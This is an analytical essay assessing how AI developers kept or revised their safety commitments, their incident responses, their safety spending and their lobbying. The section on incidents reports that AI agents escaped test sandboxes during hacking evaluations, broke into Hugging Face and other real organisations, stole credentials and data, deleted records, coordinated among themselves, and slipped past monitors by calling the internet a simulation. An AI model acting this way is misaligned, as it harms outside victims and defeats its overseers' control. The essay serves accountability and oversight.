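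Anthropic's decision to drop its duty to pause rests mostly on one of its three reasons, that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if rivals continue. The other two reasons support the decision less. Unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite thresholds, but the old policy already dealt with doubt by requiring Anthropic to assume the worst. Safeguards that nobody can build are a problem for a company that wants to continue, but a duty to pause is meant for that situation.

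That argument could be right. Whether a pause helps depends on how much one company's caution restrains the others, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about six. If one pauses, the total falls to about four. But if its absence lets the other two become more careless and each then adds three points, the total is still about six and the pause has not reduced the risk. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a reckless rival made them pointless.

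Karnofsky's argument applies to any strict rule that a company enforces on itself. If a positive test result would cost billions of dollars, the people who interpret the test will be tempted to find a negative one. One remedy is to reduce the penalty, as Anthropic did. Another is to keep the penalty but let outsiders interpret the test, which would weaken the temptation. Version 3.0 partly does this by requiring outside experts to review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. But these experts can only comment, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's mission, must also approve.

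### Clauses that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rules that can depend on what other developers do. The AI Downside describes a clause OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of February 2025, Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, but the framework does not list steps Google must take first.

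Under the OpenAI clause, the strict rule applies until a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's old policy worked the same way, but version 3.0 reversed this for the most demanding safeguards. Anthropic now has to meet them only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors are demonstrably careful. Good evidence about rivals is scarce, so a company that must prove a rival is careless before relaxing its safeguards will usually keep them strict, and one that tightens them only on proof that every rival is careful will usually leave them unchanged.

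Such clauses can also trigger one another. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its rules, and a third company could then cite OpenAI. Each would be acting within its own framework. The clauses have a reasonable purpose, because safeguards against theft or misuse achieve less if an equally capable model is freely available elsewhere. Anthropic argued similarly in June that weaker models could already do what Amazon's bypass had unlocked. The claim is easier to trust if someone outside the company that benefits has checked it.

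### Launches that tested the wording

Three companies kept their rules but released products that seemed to conflict with them. The evidence for all three cases comes from Gallagher.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" in cybersecurity. By Gallagher's reading of the Preparedness Framework, that rating called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

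OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework was ambiguous and that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. This has some logic, because a model that needs frequent human direction has fewer chances to pursue its own aims. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text was unambiguous. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On its interpretation, the safeguards therefore depend on an ability that it cannot reliably detect. Anthropic's old rule would have required a company in that position to assume that the model had the ability.

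On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before it answers. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The extra reasoning time means the comparison is not quite like-for-like, but Google had promised fresh evaluations after any "material increase in performance", with no exception for gains from longer reasoning.

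The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short report on a model's abilities and risks. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that the public had therefore used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

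The timing makes that inference plausible but does not prove it. If Google tested the updated system before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, and its fault would be giving outsiders an incomplete answer and no evidence they could check. Google could settle the question by publishing the dates of those tests and the model version they covered.

xAI's rule leaves less room for interpretation because it contains a number. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published its first complete framework, which set a maximum lie rate of 50% on the MASK test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a lie rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

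A false report from a coding agent about what it has done could be more dangerous than one from a chatbot, because the agent can change files and run programs, although it may have fewer occasions to mislead the public. Gallagher makes a similar point about the risk of losing control of such agents. xAI's defence also looks like an excuse because the company announced the exception for coding models only when it needed one. It must have been close to releasing Grok Code Fast 1 when it published the limit, and it could have written the exception into the text then.

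xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points in either direction, so a result of 49% is barely distinguishable from a failure. A careful company would want a larger margin, or at least a second run of the test.

### Anthropic's two sets of rules

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the duty to pause. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore be fined for breaking the framework but not, by Gallagher's account, for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy.

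In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it handles legal requirements in separate documents. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance documents. These are fair reasons to have two documents, but they don't explain why the one with legal force should contain the weaker promises.

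The law itself may explain this, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so each precise promise adds legal risk. If a company has a 98% chance of keeping each promise, and the promises are independent, it has a 10% chance of breaking at least one of five and a 64% chance of breaking at least one of 50. Even a company that meant to keep all 50 might prefer to put only five in its framework. A law that set minimum contents for a framework would reduce this incentive, because companies could not lower their risk by promising less than the minimum.

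Gallagher's conclusion that the voluntary policy is unenforceable may be slightly too strong. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could conceivably make such a statement in its voluntary policy. But that ban would apply more readily to a false claim about present practice than to a change of plan. Having separate documents also made little difference to the February rewrite. If the voluntary policy had been the legal one, Anthropic could still have dropped the duty to pause, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days, which it did on the first day.

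### Telling learning from retreat

Some people think these revisions show that companies weaken their safety promises under competitive pressure. Others think that a company writing rules in 2023 was guessing about models that did not exist yet, and would be foolish not to revise them. It helps to look at when the company made a revision, whether it gave notice, what reasons it gave, and what rule replaced the old one. The table covers these four points for version 3.0.

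| Feature | Suggests learning | Suggests retreat | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The rule is far from affecting any product | The rule is about to stop a launch | No known pause was due, but one threshold was getting harder to rule out |
| Notice | Outsiders see a draft and can object | The text appears when it takes effect, or afterwards | Published on the day it took effect |
| Reasons | New evidence about risks or tests | Rivals and lost business | Both |
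| What replaces the rule | Something as strict against the same danger | A goal, or nothing | More disclosure and a weaker duty to stop |

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic already had the required ASL-3 security, and would mainly have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The next threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, was more demanding. It would have required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights.

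Anthropic also relaxed its rule on notice. Version 2.2 required it to update the public text before a change took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to do so on the same day. Anthropic could easily have given a month's notice, which would have let critics respond before the board's decision was final.

Later revisions have tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose when it redacts a risk report. But it also stopped giving the fully unredacted version to all regular-clearance staff, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive it, saying some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous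 report. The tightening since February has mostly concerned who reviews and reads the evidence, and no revision has restored a general duty to stop.

By these standards the other three companies did worse than Anthropic, even though none of them formally dropped a rule. OpenAI defended its interpretation for a model it was already releasing, and Google gave its explanation after a campaign group asked. xAI's exception came a week after the rule. When a company openly rewrites a promise, outsiders can at least compare the two versions, but a reinterpreted promise looks as strict as before because its text hasn't changed.

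### The new policy's first test

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI development became a practical question within months. Under the revised policy, Anthropic asks whether the pace of progress has doubled, whether AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of that, and whether even faster progress seems likely to follow. On 8 July, version 3.4 narrowed this definition so that the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue unchanged, and that the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

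In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed a private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the definition changed. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the relevant documents. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

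On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. This fits Karnofsky's argument fairly well, since Anthropic reported meeting the threshold once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But companies are also legally liable for misleading investors in such filings, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be candid.

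Under the old policy, a model that caused this kind of acceleration would have needed security against theft by states before Anthropic could train or deploy it. The new policy instead lists projects Anthropic plans to carry out, including research on much stronger security, a central record of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Another goal was an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal for its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. A goal can therefore produce results even without a penalty for missing it, although Anthropic judged its own success in this case.

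On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model, though no rule required it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That is a different restriction, because a company can train a model and use it internally without releasing it. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

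The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument, that a company that drops its duty to pause will never pause. It also resembles the pause the old policy required, since Anthropic is holding back a model while it improves security. But a pause under the old policy ended when the company met a defined standard, whereas this one will end when Amodei is satisfied. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the field must slow down, though Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

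It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic, whose shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward a delay, a company with little interest in safety might announce one too, so a delay would be weak evidence of concern for safety. But the rise may have had other causes. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which would be more expensive to copy.

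Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework could be advice for governments. If it instead requires Anthropic to slow down under stated conditions, regardless of what its rivals do, it would restore part of the duty the company dropped in February.

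## What companies did after incidents and alarming test results

An incident shows how a company behaves without time to prepare, whereas a company chooses when to publish a policy and usually when to launch a model. Two incidents became public in July 2026, nine days apart. OpenAI and Anthropic had each been testing how well their models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. In both cases the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

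### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must find and exploit software flaws inside a sealed environment. The agents escaped, guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the answers, and broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, but it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

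Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, partly by luck. The day before, an alarm had alerted its staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was unrelated to the intrusion. While tracing that attack, they found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

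In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alarm on 19 July, but the later technical report lists warnings from well before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
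- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the public internet again.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest of these decisions to defend. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, and the agents got out through a different one. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. This suggests that staff failed to pass on information at least as much as it suggests that OpenAI put speed first. But two days was a short time to work out how the agents had taken over a service, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

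OpenAI acted quickly from 20 July. It stopped ExploitGym that day, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage, along with models derived from it. OpenAI had never meant to sell that model, so the shutdown delayed its research but probably didn't reduce its revenue. The company also accepted slower research while it tightened its network controls.

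METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour, and took no payment. Redwood Research notes that the review did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own response. The list of missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own account, though that account is more credible because it embarrasses the company.

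### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They halted all hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it could not reach one of the organisations at first. It told the public on 30 July.

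Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The test instructions had told it that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code online, where 15 outside systems ran it, and then entered a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

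Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the faulty set-up was more to blame than the models. It withdrew that view in a longer assessment on 9 September. It had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

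In July, Anthropic reported that in one of the intrusions, Opus 4.7 took credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the September assessment, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company discovered it in August while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

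| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three | Anthropic's fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11 to 13 July 2026 | From April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Time until the developer knew | About 9 days | Up to about 3 months | About 7 months |
| Time from knowing to telling the public | 1 day | 6 days | Less than 6 weeks |

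OpenAI looks faster in this table mainly because its victim noticed the attack. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months because neither Anthropic nor, as far as is known, the victims were looking for them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company made. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own hacking tests too. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed before each test. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and some of that training was still paused on 31 August. It gave no estimate of what this cost.

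The same post describes Anthropic moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. That was a larger sacrifice, but it began in the spring, before anyone at Anthropic knew of the incidents, so it is evidence of foresight rather than of how the company responds to failure. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked its tests, especially those run by outsiders.

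Outside testers can also have accidents. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

### How voluntary the disclosures were

OpenAI had little choice about whether to disclose, because Hugging Face had already gone public and contacted the FBI, and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. But OpenAI could choose how much to reveal. Its technical report describes warnings in May and June that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Disclosing those warnings is better evidence of candour than the prompt announcement.

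Anthropic had more freedom than OpenAI to decide whether to go public. Its victims had not complained, and SB 53 probably didn't require a public statement, because reports under it go to the state. But once Anthropic had told the affected organisations, any of them could have gone to the press. OpenAI's disclosure had also made an admission less damaging, since the second company to admit an incident draws less attention than the first. Anthropic took advantage of this by ending its July report with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including the claim about operational failure that it later withdrew.

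Anthropic had the records of the April intrusions for about three months before a rival's disclosure gave it a reason to search them. It then urged other developers to do the same. Johnson names Google and Meta among the other companies whose models escaped internal test environments that summer.

A disclosure can therefore improve safety at companies that never had to make one, but most of the harm falls on the company that discloses first. OpenAI would probably have faced legal trouble even if it had stayed silent, but a company whose victims haven't noticed anything could conclude from California's lawsuit that it is safer not to disclose.

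### OpenAI's pause in August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, which is above "High". A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

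On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI moved safety research into new, more secure environments first.

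OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, before it rated Astra Critical. It restarted the large run on 28 August and gave Astra the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). From 7 August it had acted on the possibility that the model might be over the threshold, which is a stricter way to apply its framework than waiting for proof. In February, by contrast, it had interpreted the same framework narrowly to release GPT-5.3-Codex.

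Some of the pause was unavoidable because agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, and even a company with no interest in safety would have stopped to rebuild them. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). That is hard to reconcile with its own posts, where OpenAI gave the incident as one of two reasons for the changes and dated the training pause from it.

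The new monitoring is stronger evidence than the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and this use continues now that training has resumed. The product delay was short. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

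OpenAI is also rewriting the framework that required it to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The new version will reportedly cover training as well as release, which would make it broader but not necessarily stricter.

Axios presented the pause as a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had just concluded that it did not need one for its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that report also described an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to sell but used heavily internally for coding, agentic work and generating data. Keeping a model from customers protects the public from misuse, but the model can still speed up development of its successors or do damage inside the company.

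The two companies differed less than it seemed, because Anthropic had paused some of its own higher-risk training that summer. It did not describe the pause until the end of August.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic had planned to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Its existing models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

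Anthropic paused general releases for a separate reason: its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve later ones.

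| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs, safety research, existing products | The Hugging Face incident and its own framework |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models; some higher-risk training | Other training, internal use of Mythos 5 and Model 2 | The intrusions it had found |
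| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of the next model | Sale of current models | A higher standard that it set itself |
| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of new frontier models | Internal use, with limits on one model | Weak misuse classifiers |

Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the pretraining delay. If that is true, the delay reveals more about Anthropic's priorities than either company's summer pause does, because no accident or written rule forced Anthropic to delay.

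### Publicity or restraint

Those who doubt that these pauses are costly signals can point to timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown on 4 June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares. The November essay came less than two weeks after those shares began trading, and their price rose after the announcement. A company might also delay to hide a chip shortage, or because its lawyers want a record of caution before the next lawsuit.

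The timing is weak evidence, however. Anthropic had so many matters pending with investors, courts and governments in 2026 that almost any announcement would have come at a convenient time. Newly listed companies also usually try to avoid telling shareholders that the next product will be late.

Amodei, however, argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it, and nothing obliges its rivals to wait. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He is not a neutral judge of that, and figures would make the claim more persuasive.

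Anthropic's staffing decisions help distinguish between these explanations. The more than 100 technical employees it is moving to safety projects come from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). If Anthropic had only lacked the chips to begin in November, its pretraining researchers would have had less to do, but the other teams would still have been busy. The transfer is therefore difficult to explain as a cover for missing hardware, although a company could still decide that good publicity justified disrupting those teams' work.

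OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause only after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its delay after the original start date had probably passed. A company that mainly wanted attention might have spoken earlier. But the late disclosures also meant that no outsider could watch either pause as it began, and the public has only the companies' word for what stopped.

Records of chip use would be the best evidence of how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. The delay was a large sacrifice if Anthropic had the computing power ready in November and gave it to safety research or left it idle, but Anthropic gave up almost nothing if the chips were not due until January. Neither company has published such records for its pause. Events in January will also be informative, particularly if Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standard it wanted to reach and lets an outsider confirm that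 it got there.

### Why companies that look harder report more incidents

The number of incidents companies report is a poor basis for ranking them, because it depends on how hard they search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer's models cause ten incidents in a year and it finds eight, while another's cause 30 and it finds three. The public record would show eight incidents for the first and three for the second, so the second would look safer even though its models caused three times as many.

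Anthropic's figures show that a company could review thousands of test transcripts in good faith, miss such events, and report a clean record. Before July, Anthropic generally waited until tests were over and then reviewed only a sample of the transcripts. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random check of 1% of all the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a check of 10% would have had a 47% chance.

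Monitors may miss an incident even when they read the right transcript. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

A company's claim that it had no incidents means little unless it also says how many runs it examined, how it chose them and what its monitors can detect. Anthropic published much of this for its wider search, in which a first scan flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts and Claude then reviewed the flagged ones. It also matters who noticed an incident first. If a company finds an intrusion that the victim missed, its detection worked, even if late. But the developer's monitoring has failed if the victim finds the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did, and there may be other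 victims who noticed nothing.

Penalties can make the bias worse. If courts, customers and journalists penalize companies only for the incidents they disclose, companies have an incentive to search less for incidents. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring every large developer to run a comparable search over its test records and publish the results.

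## What companies spend and which laws they support

A company's budget and lobbying should be good evidence of its priorities, because it decides on both long before anything goes wrong and has to give something up for each. But companies publish little about what they spend on safety. More is public about which laws they support or oppose, but this is harder to interpret, because a company may oppose a badly written safety bill in good faith, or support one partly because it will burden competitors.

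### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It made an unusually specific promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Compute means computing power, which every AI research team competes for.

Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

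The promise was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had based the 20% on the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and had not made clear how it would spread that amount over the four years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its supply doubled every year. If it gave safety research 20 units in total, at five a year, the share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth. If it gave 20 units every year, the share would fall from 20% to 2.5%.

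Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. Altman answered publicly that the company would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This promise was larger because it was no longer limited to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, but "safety efforts" can include content filters and other work that a product needs anyway. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it kept either version.

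### What companies disclose now

The figures that developers do publish measure different things. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That estimate is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which also used the figure 20%. Anthropic has announced transfers of staff to safety work, but a transfer of 100 people is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the teams they left and joined. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gave no number. The Future of Life Institute's survey included nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams, but answering was voluntary.

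Even with full disclosure, it would be unclear which work counts as safety. A hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff might have 50 people studying catastrophic risks, 150 building safeguards for products and 200 training models to follow instructions reliably. It could truthfully report that 5%, 20% or 40% of its technical staff work on safety, depending on which groups it counted. The last group is the hardest to classify because a model that does what people ask is both safer and easier to sell.

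Spending also doesn't measure results. The intrusions that Anthropic found in its test records began with a misunderstanding about whether the test environment had internet access. A cheap check of that access would have done more to prevent them than a large research budget.

### Positions on bills

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 went further than the laws that followed it. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models if those models cost more than $100 million to train. The state could also have sued these developers over mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators accepted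 many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them.

The table shows how the four companies' positions have varied since then.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed |
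| SB 53, California (2025) | Wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count instead | Endorsed it before it passed | Did not endorse it | Called it a positive step |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Supported the final version | Supported the final version, after early doubts | No clear public position | No clear public position |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Asked the White House for it | Lobbied for a ban on state laws |

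A company can reasonably oppose a state bill because fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, or because a legislature can easily regulate the wrong thing. A company that objects for these reasons should welcome a federal law that does the same job. In 2023 Altman asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models, but two years later he told them that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Two proposals from 2025 are also hard to explain as a preference for federal regulation. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The ten-year ban, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 that July, would also have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

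The two companies' support for the RAISE Act is weak evidence, because it came after the governor had negotiated a version much closer to the California law they already had to follow. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had worried that the bill could burden smaller companies, a complaint David Sacks now makes about Anthropic's own proposals.

### Money for elections

The largest AI donations have gone to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours a single light national framework, started with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic donated to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates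 who want stronger AI safeguards.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | President Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million | January 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others | Leading the Future | Over $100 million committed at launch | August 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Meta | Its own super PACs | $65 million | By February 2026 |
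| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 |

The Brockmans donated their own money, so the donations are evidence about one of OpenAI's leaders and only indirectly about the company. Still, OpenAI was publicly asking for sensible regulation while its president helped to fund a campaign against the legislator who wrote a safety law.

Anthropic's $20 million donation is consistent with its public position but did not cost it much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is more than $20 million every three hours. The donation probably hurt Anthropic more politically than financially, since the company was opposing groups close to a White House with which it was already in conflict.

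### Support for a pause, with conditions

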